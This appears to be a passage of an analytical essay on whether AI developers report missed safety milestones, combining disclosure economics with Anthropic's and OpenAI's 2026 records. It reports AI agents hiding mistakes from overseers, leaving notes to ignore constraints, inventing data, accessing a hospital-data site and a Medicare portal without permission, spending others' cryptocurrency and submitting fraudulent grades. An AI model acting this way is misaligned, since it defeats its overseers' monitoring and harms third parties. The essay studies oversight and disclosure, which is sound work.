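If Anthropic misses a goal, it does not have to stop anything and faces no penalty. A Risk Report may also leave out events from the 30 days before its publication, and the next one may come six months later, so a goal missed early in that 30-day period could stay out of the Risk Reports for about seven months. Anthropic already promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models, and it could apply the same limit to missed goals.

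Anthropic would breach its policy by leaving a missed goal out of its next Risk Report, though not by missing the goal itself. Employees could notice the omission, since at least 200 of them receive the report without redactions, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its safeguards are good enough. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify its board, but telling the public is optional.

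### Critics and defenders of the change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, expected some readers to object to the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On this view, the company mainly gave up the appearance of a binding promise.

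That argument also counts against the old policy, because Anthropic benefited from a promise that many people thought was firmer than it was. According to Williams and Freund, the company did not correct this impression, and some people now trust its commitments less. They also report a dispute over how strong the original pledge was.

Williams and Freund worry mainly that, without its pledge to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risks. A company that broke such a pledge would have faced public scrutiny and perhaps intervention by regulators. It will not face the same reaction if it publishes its finding that the risk is too high and then proceeds anyway. A pause would also have been a credible warning to everyone else. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. They point out that Anthropic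 could have promised minimum staffing for its roadmap goals or required its board to approve the release of more capable models.

Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the change more favorably after comparing it with the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, but it believed that pausing would put less careful rivals in the lead. It could have kept the pledge and used the escape clause, but then it would have been tempted to describe its added risk as small even when it was not. Or it could have dropped the pledge and explained why. Williams and Freund prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

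Persuasion theory supports part of this defense. Under the old policy, the developer had an incentive not to declare a capability threshold, and also to hide a missing safeguard or define it so loosely that it could never count as missing. If no pause follows, the developer has less reason to hide these problems, but its report is also less useful to anyone who wanted a reason to stop. The new policy therefore seems more likely than the old one to produce reports of missed goals, though those reports seem less likely to have consequences.

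*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Anthropic had not promised to do this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay that also proposes principles for legislation. The decision is evidence against the fear that Anthropic would never hold back without a pledge, but outsiders could not have relied on it in advance, and Anthropic can reverse it when it chooses.

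### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement on internal controls and audits. Mascellino describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after deployment.
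2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved in the first three layers and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The fourth layer is the most useful for missed milestones because directors can stop a project. The third also helps because an auditor who reports to the committee makes it harder for managers to filter what directors hear. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and the published terms set no date for any report. A company could therefore follow all four layers without telling investors or the public that it had missed a milestone.

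Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord mentions that laws or regulations might follow, so companies that want to avoid stricter rules have some reason to comply. Amodei called it only "a start", Basu reports, but the president's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

On the same day, according to Basu's summary, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The case shows how the second layer can fail. The warnings had reached people with the power to act, so a promise of internal reporting alone would not have changed the outcome.

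### OpenAI's deadlines for disclosing incidents

Under pressure, OpenAI has gone further than the accord by giving itself deadlines. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about another incident for weeks and hid it while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI responded in a post, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard for revealing AI alignment*, that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents. The Next Web adds that OpenAI had already signed a European code of practice with reporting deadlines for serious incidents.

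The resulting procedure appeared on 16 September 2026. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, explain that any employee may flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review. OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation, which usually involve other companies, take longer. OpenAI may publish an initial notice first, but it can delay details for security or legal reasons, or to give others time to fix a flaw. Employees who favor disclosing a case but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

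Fixed deadlines make silence easier to challenge, and six business days is far quicker than the months Anthropic allows itself for missed goals. The procedure should also make disclosure faster than it was before, since the earliest of the six incidents OpenAI disclosed that day had happened the previous October. But OpenAI chooses the track for each case, which determines the deadline, and outsiders who don't know about a case can't tell that its deadline has passed.

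The procedure also covers misbehavior by models, not missed milestones. OpenAI would have to disclose what a model did if the company's monitoring system failed to catch it hiding its mistakes, but would not have to disclose that the monitoring system was six months late.

### What it costs to break each promise

The devices differ most in what a developer loses by breaking its word. They appear below in order from the largest loss to the smallest, based on a judgment about how they usually work.

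| Device | What breaking it costs | Common way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract that ties funding to evidence | The next payment, and possibly a lawsuit for fraud | The investor waives the condition |
| Statute | A fine or court order, if the authorities find out | Vague duties, or fines smaller than the gain from silence |
| Access for outside assessors | A visible break with the assessor, or the effort of deceiving an expert | Narrow access and redactions |
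| Reputation | Future trust, if the truth comes out | Secrecy |
| Public pledge alone | Criticism | Rewriting the pledge before it falls due |

A contract is the first option to consider because it can withhold the money the developer hoped to keep by staying silent. But only the people who signed it can enforce it. An investor who would rather see the model released than wait for a safeguard can waive its conditions, even if other people bear the risk.

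A statute can protect those people, but its rank depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of detection. The $47 million startup gains $43.8 million by hiding its missing prototype. If the authorities caught this half the time, only a fine above about $88 million would deter it. Halting the project would cost the developer more than most fines, so a law that let a regulator do so could rank above a contract.

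Outside assessors make it more likely that withheld bad news will be detected, which makes contracts, statutes and reputation more effective. Anthropic's policy gives them a limited role. It requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review at any time. The reviewers see nearly everything and may publish their disagreements, as long as they do not reveal confidential information.

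A developer loses little by breaking a public pledge unless one of the other devices backs it. In September 2026, seven months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its draft prospectus for a share offering set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to a Reuters report that Basu summarises. Some observers trusted the company less after it dropped the promise, but it could still expect to raise a very large amount of money.

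## When silence can be read as bad news

Most of the ways to commit a developer to reporting bad news are weak, but outsiders may not need them. If every developer with good news shares it, outsiders can infer that those who stay silent have bad news. Economists call this argument unraveling. Developers with the best news disclose first, which makes silence look worse and gives those with the next-best news a reason to disclose too, and so on down. If the argument held for AI, a law against lying would make a duty to report missed milestones unnecessary.

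### The unraveling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the argument with boxes of apples. A customer can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and knows the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or be vague, but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", the customer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". If there is no label, the customer should assume the box is empty. A seller who expects customers to reason this way does best to write the exact number.

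The same reasoning applies to a safety test. Suppose that a developer's score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that investors value its system according to the score they expect. If only developers with scores above 90 published them, investors would expect an average of 45 from the silent ones. Developers with scores between 45 and 90 would then gain by publishing. Once they did, the average among the silent would fall to 22.5, and everyone above that would publish too. This continues until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain by speaking. (The calculations with this test are new. They use equations from Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, which makes the same argument with students' grades.)

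Interpreting silence takes only one step of reasoning when a developer has either met or missed a milestone. Developers that met it say so, and outsiders conclude that the rest missed it.

The argument depends on four premises:

- **Nobody can fake the evidence.** A diamond seller can guarantee a stone's weight because anyone can weigh it later. In another of Grossman's examples, a doctor claims to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which is not specific enough to check.
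- **Everyone knows that the developer has the evidence.** Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, makes a strong version of this assumption about a salesman with several pieces of data. The buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and so always notices when something is missing.
- **Disclosure is free.** The developer spends nothing on explaining or proving its result, and loses nothing by letting rivals see it.
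- **The audience is skeptical.** Milgrom's buyer assumes that whatever the salesman holds back is as bad as it could be.

Grossman considers a monopolist selling a new product to customers it will never meet again, so neither competition nor reputation keeps it honest. The seller still discloses everything. Under these assumptions, a law that requires disclosure adds nothing to a law against fraud.

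A guarantee can sometimes replace evidence that nobody can check. A carmaker may be unable to prove how well it built a car, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down. Grossman shows that buyers who dislike risk will take anything less than a full warranty as a sign that the seller is trying to mislead them. An AI developer could accept liability for any harm its system causes, although no company could pay for the largest disasters.

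### When outsiders do not know whether a result exists

Managers often hold back information that would move the share price without affecting future earnings, such as a forecast of this year's profit. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) tries to explain why, using a model in which investors are unsure whether the manager has any information, and a manager without any cannot prove it.

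In the test example, let p be the chance that the developer has no result, perhaps because it never ran the test. Developers without a result would score 50 on average. Developers with a result hide it if it is below some level T. A developer that scores exactly T gains nothing either way, so T must equal the score that investors expect from a silent developer:

T = [p × 50 + (1 − p) × (T/100) × (T/2)] / [p + (1 − p) × (T/100)].

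The bottom line is the chance that a developer stays silent. The top line adds the average score of developers with no result to that of developers hiding one, each multiplied by its probability. The solution is

T = 100 × √p / (1 + √p).

| Chance that the developer has no result | Developers hide scores below | Share of developers that stay silent | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
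| 0% | 0 | 0% | – |
| 1% | 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 4% | 17 | 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 33 | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 41 | 71% | 29% |

When a few developers have no result to report, many more can hide bad results. If one developer in a hundred has no result, one in ten stays silent, and nine in ten of the silent developers are hiding a bad result. Investors know this but cannot tell which silent developers have no result, so they treat every silent developer as if it had scored 9 instead of 0. This hurts the developers with no result, because investors would credit them with 50 if they could identify them.

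The remedy is to let outsiders find out whether a result exists, even if they cannot see the result itself. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, finds that companies hide less as investors become more likely to know whether there is anything to hide. But a company's expected selling price falls as that likelihood rises from a low level, and increases only once the likelihood is already high. A company might therefore resist the first steps toward openness even if it would welcome later ones.

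Leaks from unnamed staff to journalists may bring out some bad results, but they may also make a developer's silence harder to interpret. This is an inference from the model in *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2024), where investors also hear news that may or may not be accurate, and a manager decides whether to disclose before knowing what that news will be. If the news tends to be more accurate when the manager is informed, informed managers no longer follow a predictable rule such as "publish everything above 33".

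### When reporting is costly

Even if everyone knows that a result exists, the developer may stay silent because disclosure is costly. Zhu (2015), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises the best-known model of such silence, which the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia published in 1983. In this model, the manager discloses only news above a certain level because disclosure has a cost.

In the test example, suppose publishing costs the equivalent of c points. A developer that scores exactly T gets T − c if it publishes. If it stays silent, investors credit it with the average of all scores below T, which is T/2. The two payoffs are equal at the threshold, so T = 2c. If publishing costs 10 points, developers therefore hide every score below 20, and investors credit the silent ones with 10. A developer that scored 15 would get only 5 by publishing, so it prefers silence. If the cost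 reaches 50 points, nobody publishes.

Smith repeats a common criticism, that the model treats the cost of disclosure as the same whatever the news. In practice, the cost often depends on how rivals react. If a company's good news discourages its rivals, it has two reasons to publish, and unraveling works again. If the good news would also help the rivals, the company may keep it secret. An AI developer with an effective safeguard might not want competitors to copy it, so its silence could conceal a success.

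News can also be good for one audience and bad for another. Smith describes a model in which another party can harm the company and is more likely to do so the better the news is. The company may then disclose only middling results. For example, a test showing that an AI system is unusually capable could please investors but alarm officials.

The burden of disclosure is a weaker excuse for silence about a missed milestone, because a developer that has met its goal can say so in one sentence. Publishing proof is riskier, since it may reveal how a safeguard works and how to get around it, but a developer could show the proof to an outside assessor and publish only the conclusion.

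Companies do hide information they plainly have. Smith cites studies that found firms frequently redact parts of the contracts they must file with the US securities regulator. But managers also publish bad news more often than these models can explain. Smith suggests that they may want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits over late disclosure. Some developers may report missed milestones for the same reasons, rather than because of what outsiders would infer from silence.

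### When readers are not skeptical enough

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the premise about skepticism in a simple game where a sender chose whether to share private information with a receiver, who then acted. Senders shared favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback.

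How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. Senders therefore withheld because they had correctly judged that withholding would work, not because they had failed to think the game through.

In the test example, suppose everyone knows that the developer has a score, but a quarter of investors assume that a silent developer is average and estimate its score at 50. The other investors draw the right conclusion, and the system's value reflects the average of all investors' estimates. Developers then hide every score below 20. If half of investors assume that silent developers are average, developers hide every score below 33, as they would if a quarter of developers had no result.

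Professional investors may be warier than the receivers in the laboratory. But feedback made those receivers more skeptical, and investors in AI rarely get feedback about missing safeguards, which may cause no visible harm for years.

Readers also have limited time. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's data. The salesman reports the most favorable items, and the buyer can conclude only that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. If a developer runs 40 tests with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and readers can take in only five, the fifth-best score will be about 88 on average. Readers will know that the other 35 scores are no higher than the fifth-best, but not whether any of them is very low.

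### When waiting makes a better impression

*Not Only What but Also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2014) extends Dye's model to a manager who may learn up to two results over two periods. If the manager publishes only one, investors value the company more highly when it is published in the second period than in the first. This is surprising because a company that publishes early might seem less likely to be hiding something.

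This is because, if a manager who published nothing in the first period already had the result that investors have not seen, it must have been too low to publish by itself. Investors can therefore rule out some of the middling results that the manager might otherwise be hiding.

This has two opposite effects on investors' estimate of a silent developer's score, as the earlier example shows. When a quarter of developers have no result, a silent developer has a 50% chance of hiding a score below 33, and the hidden scores average 17. If investors can rule out hidden scores between 20 and 33, the average hidden score falls to 10, which lowers their estimate. But the chance that the developer is hiding anything also falls, to 37.5%, which raises it. Overall, the estimate rises from 33 to 35. Guttman and colleagues prove that the estimate never falls, because the scores that investors rule out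 are always below what they expected from a silent manager.

A developer with one good safety result may therefore benefit from withholding it for a while, especially if a better one might arrive. This applies only if when the developer learns a result is unrelated to how good it is. For a milestone with a public deadline, the two are closely related. A developer that announces in March that it has met a goal due in January also reveals that it missed the deadline.

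### How the choice of what to report changes the work

All of these models take the quality of the project as given. In *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014), the agent also chooses the project, and being free to hide bad results leads it to choose badly.

In the paper's example, an agent chooses between two projects, and outsiders cannot see which one it picks. The safe project always yields 4. The risky one yields 0 or 6 with equal chance, for an average of 3. The agent cares only about what outsiders believe the outcome to be. With some probability, say 50%, it receives evidence of the outcome, which it can show or hide.

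If outsiders expect the safe project, they assume that a silent agent has produced 4. The agent can then secretly switch to the risky project, show a 6 and hide a 0. On average, outsiders would credit it with

0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 6) = 4.5.

Since the agent gains by switching to the risky project, outsiders cannot sensibly expect it to choose the safe one. They expect the risky project and interpret silence on that assumption, so the agent gets an average credit of 3. It would have had 4 if it could have promised to choose the safe project. In other cases the agent can lose up to half of what the best project would have earned it.

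An AI developer may face a similar choice between a safety method that reliably gives moderate results and one that would be impressive if it worked but might fail completely. If the developer can hide failures, it has a reason to prefer the riskier method, even when investors interpret its silence correctly.

The distortion disappears if the agent cannot influence which results are disclosed. Ben-Porath and colleagues find that the agent then chooses the best project, whether outsiders see every outcome or a random selection. The same is true if outsiders see none, provided the agent also cares about the true outcome. This is a reason to mandate reporting even if nobody is fooled.

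Relying on critics to expose failures can cause the opposite problem. Suppose, in a new example, that the safe project still yields 4, the risky one yields 0 or 10, and only a hostile critic can obtain evidence, and succeeds half of the time. The critic would reveal a 0 but not a 10, so the agent chooses the safe project, even though the risky one is worth 5 on average. Ben-Porath and colleagues find that the agent chooses well only if it and the critic are equally likely to have evidence. An outside assessor that publishes both good and bad results would avoid both distortions.

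### A dated milestone and an unannounced test

A public milestone with a date removes the uncertainty in Dye's model about whether the company has the relevant information. Anthropic's goal of keeping central records of its critical development activities is due on 1 January 2027. After that date, everyone will know that the company knows whether the records exist. Since it could easily say if it had met the goal, outsiders should conclude from a long silence that it has probably missed it.

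Silence about an unannounced internal evaluation is weaker evidence of bad news than silence about a dated milestone, because outsiders cannot tell whether the developer ran the evaluation. Suppose 100 developers have systems that each have a 20% chance of failing a test, and half of the developers run it. Forty pass and say so, ten fail and keep quiet, and 50 have nothing to report. Only ten of the 60 silent developers, or 17%, are hiding a failure. If all 100 had instead faced a dated milestone with the same failure rate, 20 would have stayed silent, all of them hiding a miss.

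Vague wording can make a dated milestone much more like an unannounced test. Suppose the goal is so loose that 30 of the 100 developers cannot honestly say whether they have met it. Of the other 70, 56 have met it and say so, and 14 have missed it and keep quiet. Those 14 can claim that they, like the 30, cannot tell whether they met the goal. Only 14 of the 44 silent developers, or 32%, are hiding a miss.

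A milestone can be vague about its date or its standard. A goal for "the coming months" never clearly falls due. OpenAI's framework refers to "sufficient" safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell when the company considers its safeguards sufficient. A loose standard also makes success easy to claim, so a developer's announcement that it has met one proves little.

Even precise wording does not help if a safeguard is due only once a model crosses a capability threshold. Outsiders cannot see the crossing, so as far as they know, the safeguard is not due yet. This especially affects safeguards against the most dangerous capabilities, because developers usually tie these safeguards to thresholds instead of dates.

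Outsiders also need to know when a developer's update was due. Anthropic's policy sets no deadline for updates on individual goals, so outsiders could infer little from silence on 2 January, but a great deal if the next Risk Report required to cover the goal omitted it.

A developer that wanted outsiders to trust its tests could treat them like dated milestones, announcing each one beforehand with its pass mark and the date the result is due. Outsiders would then read silence after that date as bad news, so a developer that expects to fail would prefer not to announce the test.

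### When silence is good news

If a developer has committed to publishing bad news, silence is a good sign. Suppose 100 developers promise to run the test and publish any failure within a week, and 20 of them fail. If they all keep the promise, every silent developer has passed. If they publish only 80% of the failures, four of the 84 silent developers, or about 5%, are hiding one. OpenAI's procedure for disclosing incidents is a commitment of this kind, so a month without disclosures is reassuring to the extent that outsiders believe the company would have followed the procedure.

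Silence can also be good news in Senkov's model. If the agent has promised to report completion, silence makes the principal more willing to keep paying. Without that promise, silence would not be reassuring, because unraveling works only for news the agent wants to share, and reporting completion ends the agent's funding.

Reading silence as bad news also requires that the agent gain from every improvement in the principal's beliefs. Grossman's seller does, because each additional apple raises the price. But Senkov's investor decides only whether to continue funding. If the startup that costs $40 million a year promptly reports completion, the investor is willing to fund it to the end without seeing a prototype. A startup with a prototype then gains nothing by showing it, so silence doesn't necessarily mean that a startup has no prototype.

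The startup that costs $47 million a year is different, because its investor will not start without expecting to learn about the prototype. If the startup can prove that it has a prototype, it may not need to promise to disclose it. The investor can stop funding after 0.82 years, the date it prefers, unless it has seen a prototype by then, so a startup that has one will show it. This argument combines the two theories and assumes that the investor can rely on hearing about completion. The startup would still rather make a binding promise, because that lets it delay the check until 1.95 years.

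Unraveling can therefore lead a developer to disclose a missed milestone even if it never promised to, but this works most reliably in the same marginal projects in which Senkov's agent would have promised to report one. Under either theory, the developer has little reason to disclose if the investor is happy to continue anyway.

Which theory applies depends on the report. The unraveling argument suits a clear public milestone that the developer would be glad to announce it had met, provided the announcement affects its funding or permission. Dye's model suits tests that outsiders may not know about and thresholds that only the developer can measure. Verrecchia's model suits results that are expensive to prove or useful to rivals. A developer would rather not mention incidents at all, so outsiders need it to keep a promise to report them or obey a law that requires it to.

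Applying the wrong theory can lead an investor to seriously underestimate the risk. Among the developers that may or may not have run the unannounced test, 60 are silent, and 20 of those have a system that would fail it, whether or not they ran it. An investor who treated their silence as if they had promised to report failures would put the risk at about 5% instead of 33%.

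## What frontier developers have reported, and when

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was short of money in 2026. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Senkov's model predicts that developers in this position will promise to report only good news, or promise nothing. Both companies still published bad news about their models and, less often, about their safety work.

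Most of this bad news concerned incidents and pauses, because few developers publish safety goals with deadlines. Anthropic publishes them in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, so the roadmap is the most direct evidence on whether a well-funded developer will report a missed milestone.

### Anthropic's record on its own goals

Anthropic's log of changes to the roadmap had 12 entries by late November 2026. One of the roadmap's goals concerns Claude's Constitution, the company's public statement of how its models should behave. The goal covered both keeping that document up to date and testing whether models follow it.

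| Logged in 2026 | Goal and date due | What Anthropic reported | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Begin ambitious security projects (1 April) | Met, with two projects chosen | 1 day after |
| 2 April | Internal report on data retention (1 April) | Met on 29 March | 1 day after |
| 5 May | New data retention goal, or notice that there would be none (11 May) | No new goal | 6 days before |
| 5 May | Study of extreme security practices (15 May) | Moved to 30 September | 10 days before |
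| 8 July | Policy proposals for governments (1 July) | Met | 7 days after |
| 10 July | Claude's Constitution (1 October) | Wording changed | 83 days before |
| 29 July | Study of extreme security practices (30 September) | Wrong date on the page corrected | 63 days before |
| 19 October | The same study, and a prototype for verifying model outputs (30 September) | Both "broadly achieved" | 19 days after |
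| 19 October | General security improvements (1 July 2027) | Two areas added | 8 months before |
| 19 October | Automated search for weaknesses in safeguards (1 January 2027) | Met on 6 October | 74 days before |
| 19 October | Claude's Constitution (1 October) | Retired, with some work not done as intended | 18 days after |
| 19 October | Two policy papers (15 December and 15 January 2027) | Added | – |

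Twelve goals with dates have appeared on the roadmap since February, and five are not yet due. Of the other seven, Anthropic met five, postponed one and then mostly met it, and retired one with part of the work undone. The goal for policy proposals counts as met on time because Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, which fulfilled it, is dated June. Anthropic later replaced that goal with the two policy papers.

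None of the entries describes a goal as missed, but the retired one was at least a partial miss. Anthropic had promised to "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that its models are aligned, which means having people attack them to find flaws. It wrote in the goal that the few limited exercises done by February did not count as thorough. In October, the company wrote that it had done this work, but less extensively than it had intended. It had also stopped routinely checking its training data against the Constitution, because the check found nothing that other reviews had not caught. That may be a sensible reason to stop, but readers learned of it only after the date had passed.

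The study of extreme security practices is a more favorable example. When Anthropic postponed it in May, the company also wrote in the log that early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. Nothing forced Anthropic to publish this doubt. When it reported on the study in October, it also admitted that it had prioritized other work over the matching physical security.

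Anthropic was less open about the July change to the Constitution goal, which it calls a clarification in the log. The company had promised to update the public document within 90 days of relevant internal updates. Under the new wording, the 90 days begin only when it deploys a model trained on the updated version, which gives it more time.

Anthropic therefore relaxed two goals before their deadlines and admitted two shortfalls after the deadlines had passed, if the missing physical security counts as a shortfall. These numbers are too small to clearly support the prediction that developers rewrite milestones more often than they admit missing them. The prediction that developers report safety misses mainly when these threaten revenue or a release has even less support, since Anthropic reported both shortfalls although neither seems to have delayed a product.

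The log also shows that a short silence can be misleading. Three goals came due on 30 September and 1 October, and Anthropic updated none of them until 19 October. An outsider who took the silence as bad news would have been mostly wrong about two of the three. The company also waited 13 days to announce that it had finished its automated search for weaknesses almost three months early. It seems to publish its updates in batches, which delays good news as long as bad news.

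Most of these goals were also fairly safe to promise, because they required a report, a prototype or a policy paper, which a company can usually produce if it assigns enough people. Anthropic wrote in February that it was highly confident of meeting the two April goals. It was only moderately confident about the automated search, where it both ran the test and judged the result. In 24 comparisons with the best human submissions, the automated system won 23 and tied one.

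Anthropic's plainest admission of a missed deadline came in October 2024, before the roadmap, when it disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month limit. This was one of four ways it had fallen short of its own policy. Another was that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, which could make the model look less capable than it was. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and announced them together with the new policy that extended the limit.

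### Dated goals at other developers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear to publish no comparable list of dated safety goals, but they have made individual promises with dates. Google DeepMind said in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) that it aimed to put its framework into practice by early 2025. In February 2025, it reported that it had done so for models such as Gemini 2.0. Meta and other companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework a week before that summit.

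xAI missed a deadline of this kind and did not report it. In February 2025 it published a draft framework and promised a revised version within three months. TechCrunch's *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (2025) reported that the deadline of 10 May passed without any acknowledgement from the company. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, had noticed. xAI published the finished framework in August. This is what the unraveling argument would predict, since a company that had met the deadline would have had something to show. But the promised document was public, so anyone could check. A missed deadline for an internal safeguard could have gone unnoticed.

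OpenAI made its clearest promise of 2026 in early September, when it said it would publish its framework for disclosing incidents within weeks. It gave no exact date, and published the framework on 16 September.

### OpenAI's nineteen cases

OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The first six cases under the new framework included models that left notes telling their future selves to ignore constraints, hid mistakes from their overseers, or invented data. Forlini judged none of them as serious as the Hugging Face breach.

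By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most had happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The four newest cases all happened in June. OpenAI marked two of them as critical, including one in which a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In a case not marked critical, a model spent someone else's cryptocurrency.

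OpenAI was slow both to notice these events and to report them. It learned of three of the four only in August or September, two or three months after they happened, and then took up to two more months to publish them. The unauthorised payment took place on 26 June, and OpenAI found it in September. OpenAI seems to have known about the fourth much earlier and to have waited about four months to publish it.

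OpenAI apparently did not know what its models had done, whereas the agent in Senkov's model always knows its own progress. In the hospital data case, the AI system that graded the model's work marked some answers correct and did not consistently flag the behavior. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, which implies that it had not monitored all of it before. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that reports no failures is concealing them or did not look for them.

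Reporting was faster in at least one case. The most recent of the 19, in which an AI grader tried to submit fraudulent findings, happened on 6 October and was public within ten days.

The 19 cases show that safeguards were missing, but none was a missed milestone, because OpenAI had never promised to have the relevant safeguards ready by a certain date. OpenAI blamed the incidents partly on insufficient security controls. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that models had improved faster than the company expected and that it could also change some things internally.

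OpenAI also reported problems with its safety work before it had this framework. According to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post on a community site, the company disclosed in May that it had accidentally graded some models' written reasoning during training. This is against its policy, because a model could learn to hide what it is thinking. OpenAI found no clear evidence of harm. In July it paused an internal deployment to build new safeguards and described the reasons in detail. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised the pause and the disclosure but argued that the underlying problem remained. These two reports are closer to reports of missed milestones than most of the 19 cases are.

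### The German wiki and the Medicare portal

OpenAI was less forthcoming about an incident on a German-language coding forum. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that researchers documented activity by OpenAI's agents going back to mid-May, including more than 15,000 reported edits. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly hidden the incident for weeks, and the company confirmed it only after others had made it public. It said it had not disclosed the case because it was similar to ones it had already shared.

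The Next Web accepts part of this explanation. The Hugging Face breach had security consequences for another company, while OpenAI regarded the forum activity as a research finding. A spokesperson also denied that OpenAI's legal team had discouraged an investigation. But the similarity between the incidents is a poor reason not to disclose both, because outsiders can learn from a second case that the first was not a fluke.

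In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". It is unclear whether this is the hospital data case, because OpenAI has not named the website involved in that case.

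It is also unclear when OpenAI discovered the breach. It may have known in June and kept Australia's government uninformed for three months, or it may have found out only in September, as with other incidents from June, in which case the delay was a failure of monitoring. The government had no power over OpenAI's training runs, so the late notice fits the prediction that a body that can halt a project is told sooner than one that cannot. The evidence is weak, though, because no body with that power is known to have been told earlier.

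### Astra's "Critical" rating

OpenAI reported its test results for Astra much more quickly, giving notice on 7 August, within a day of reaching its own conclusion. It had disclosed the Hugging Face breach less than three weeks earlier, and officials and journalists were already watching its cyber work closely.

Officials may have found the rating alarming, but investors could read it as proof that OpenAI had built an unusually capable model. The company therefore had less reason to hide it than it would have to hide a missing safeguard. Outside testing later supported the rating. The AI Security Institute reported on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two Astra models with their safeguards switched off had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run.

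A more plainly bad finding from OpenAI was that Astra's written reasoning revealed substantially less about potential misbehavior than before (Fortune, 2026). Developers rely on this reasoning to monitor their models, so one of OpenAI's safeguards had become weaker. Publishing the finding counts against the view that a well-funded developer reports only good news. But OpenAI released Astra anyway, and it had set no public standard for this safeguard that the result could have failed to meet.

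### Anthropic's delayed model

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic had recently decided that the next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay.

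The essay described two other delays, which some news coverage conflated with the first. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei explained that Anthropic had paused some launches because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of a frontier model while it improved monitoring.

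These count as missed milestones here because safeguards that Anthropic considered necessary for the next stage were not ready when that stage was due to begin. But Anthropic set the pre-training standard only recently, and outsiders had no earlier version to compare it with. The classifier delay is the more straightforward admission, because the company found that an existing safeguard fell short.

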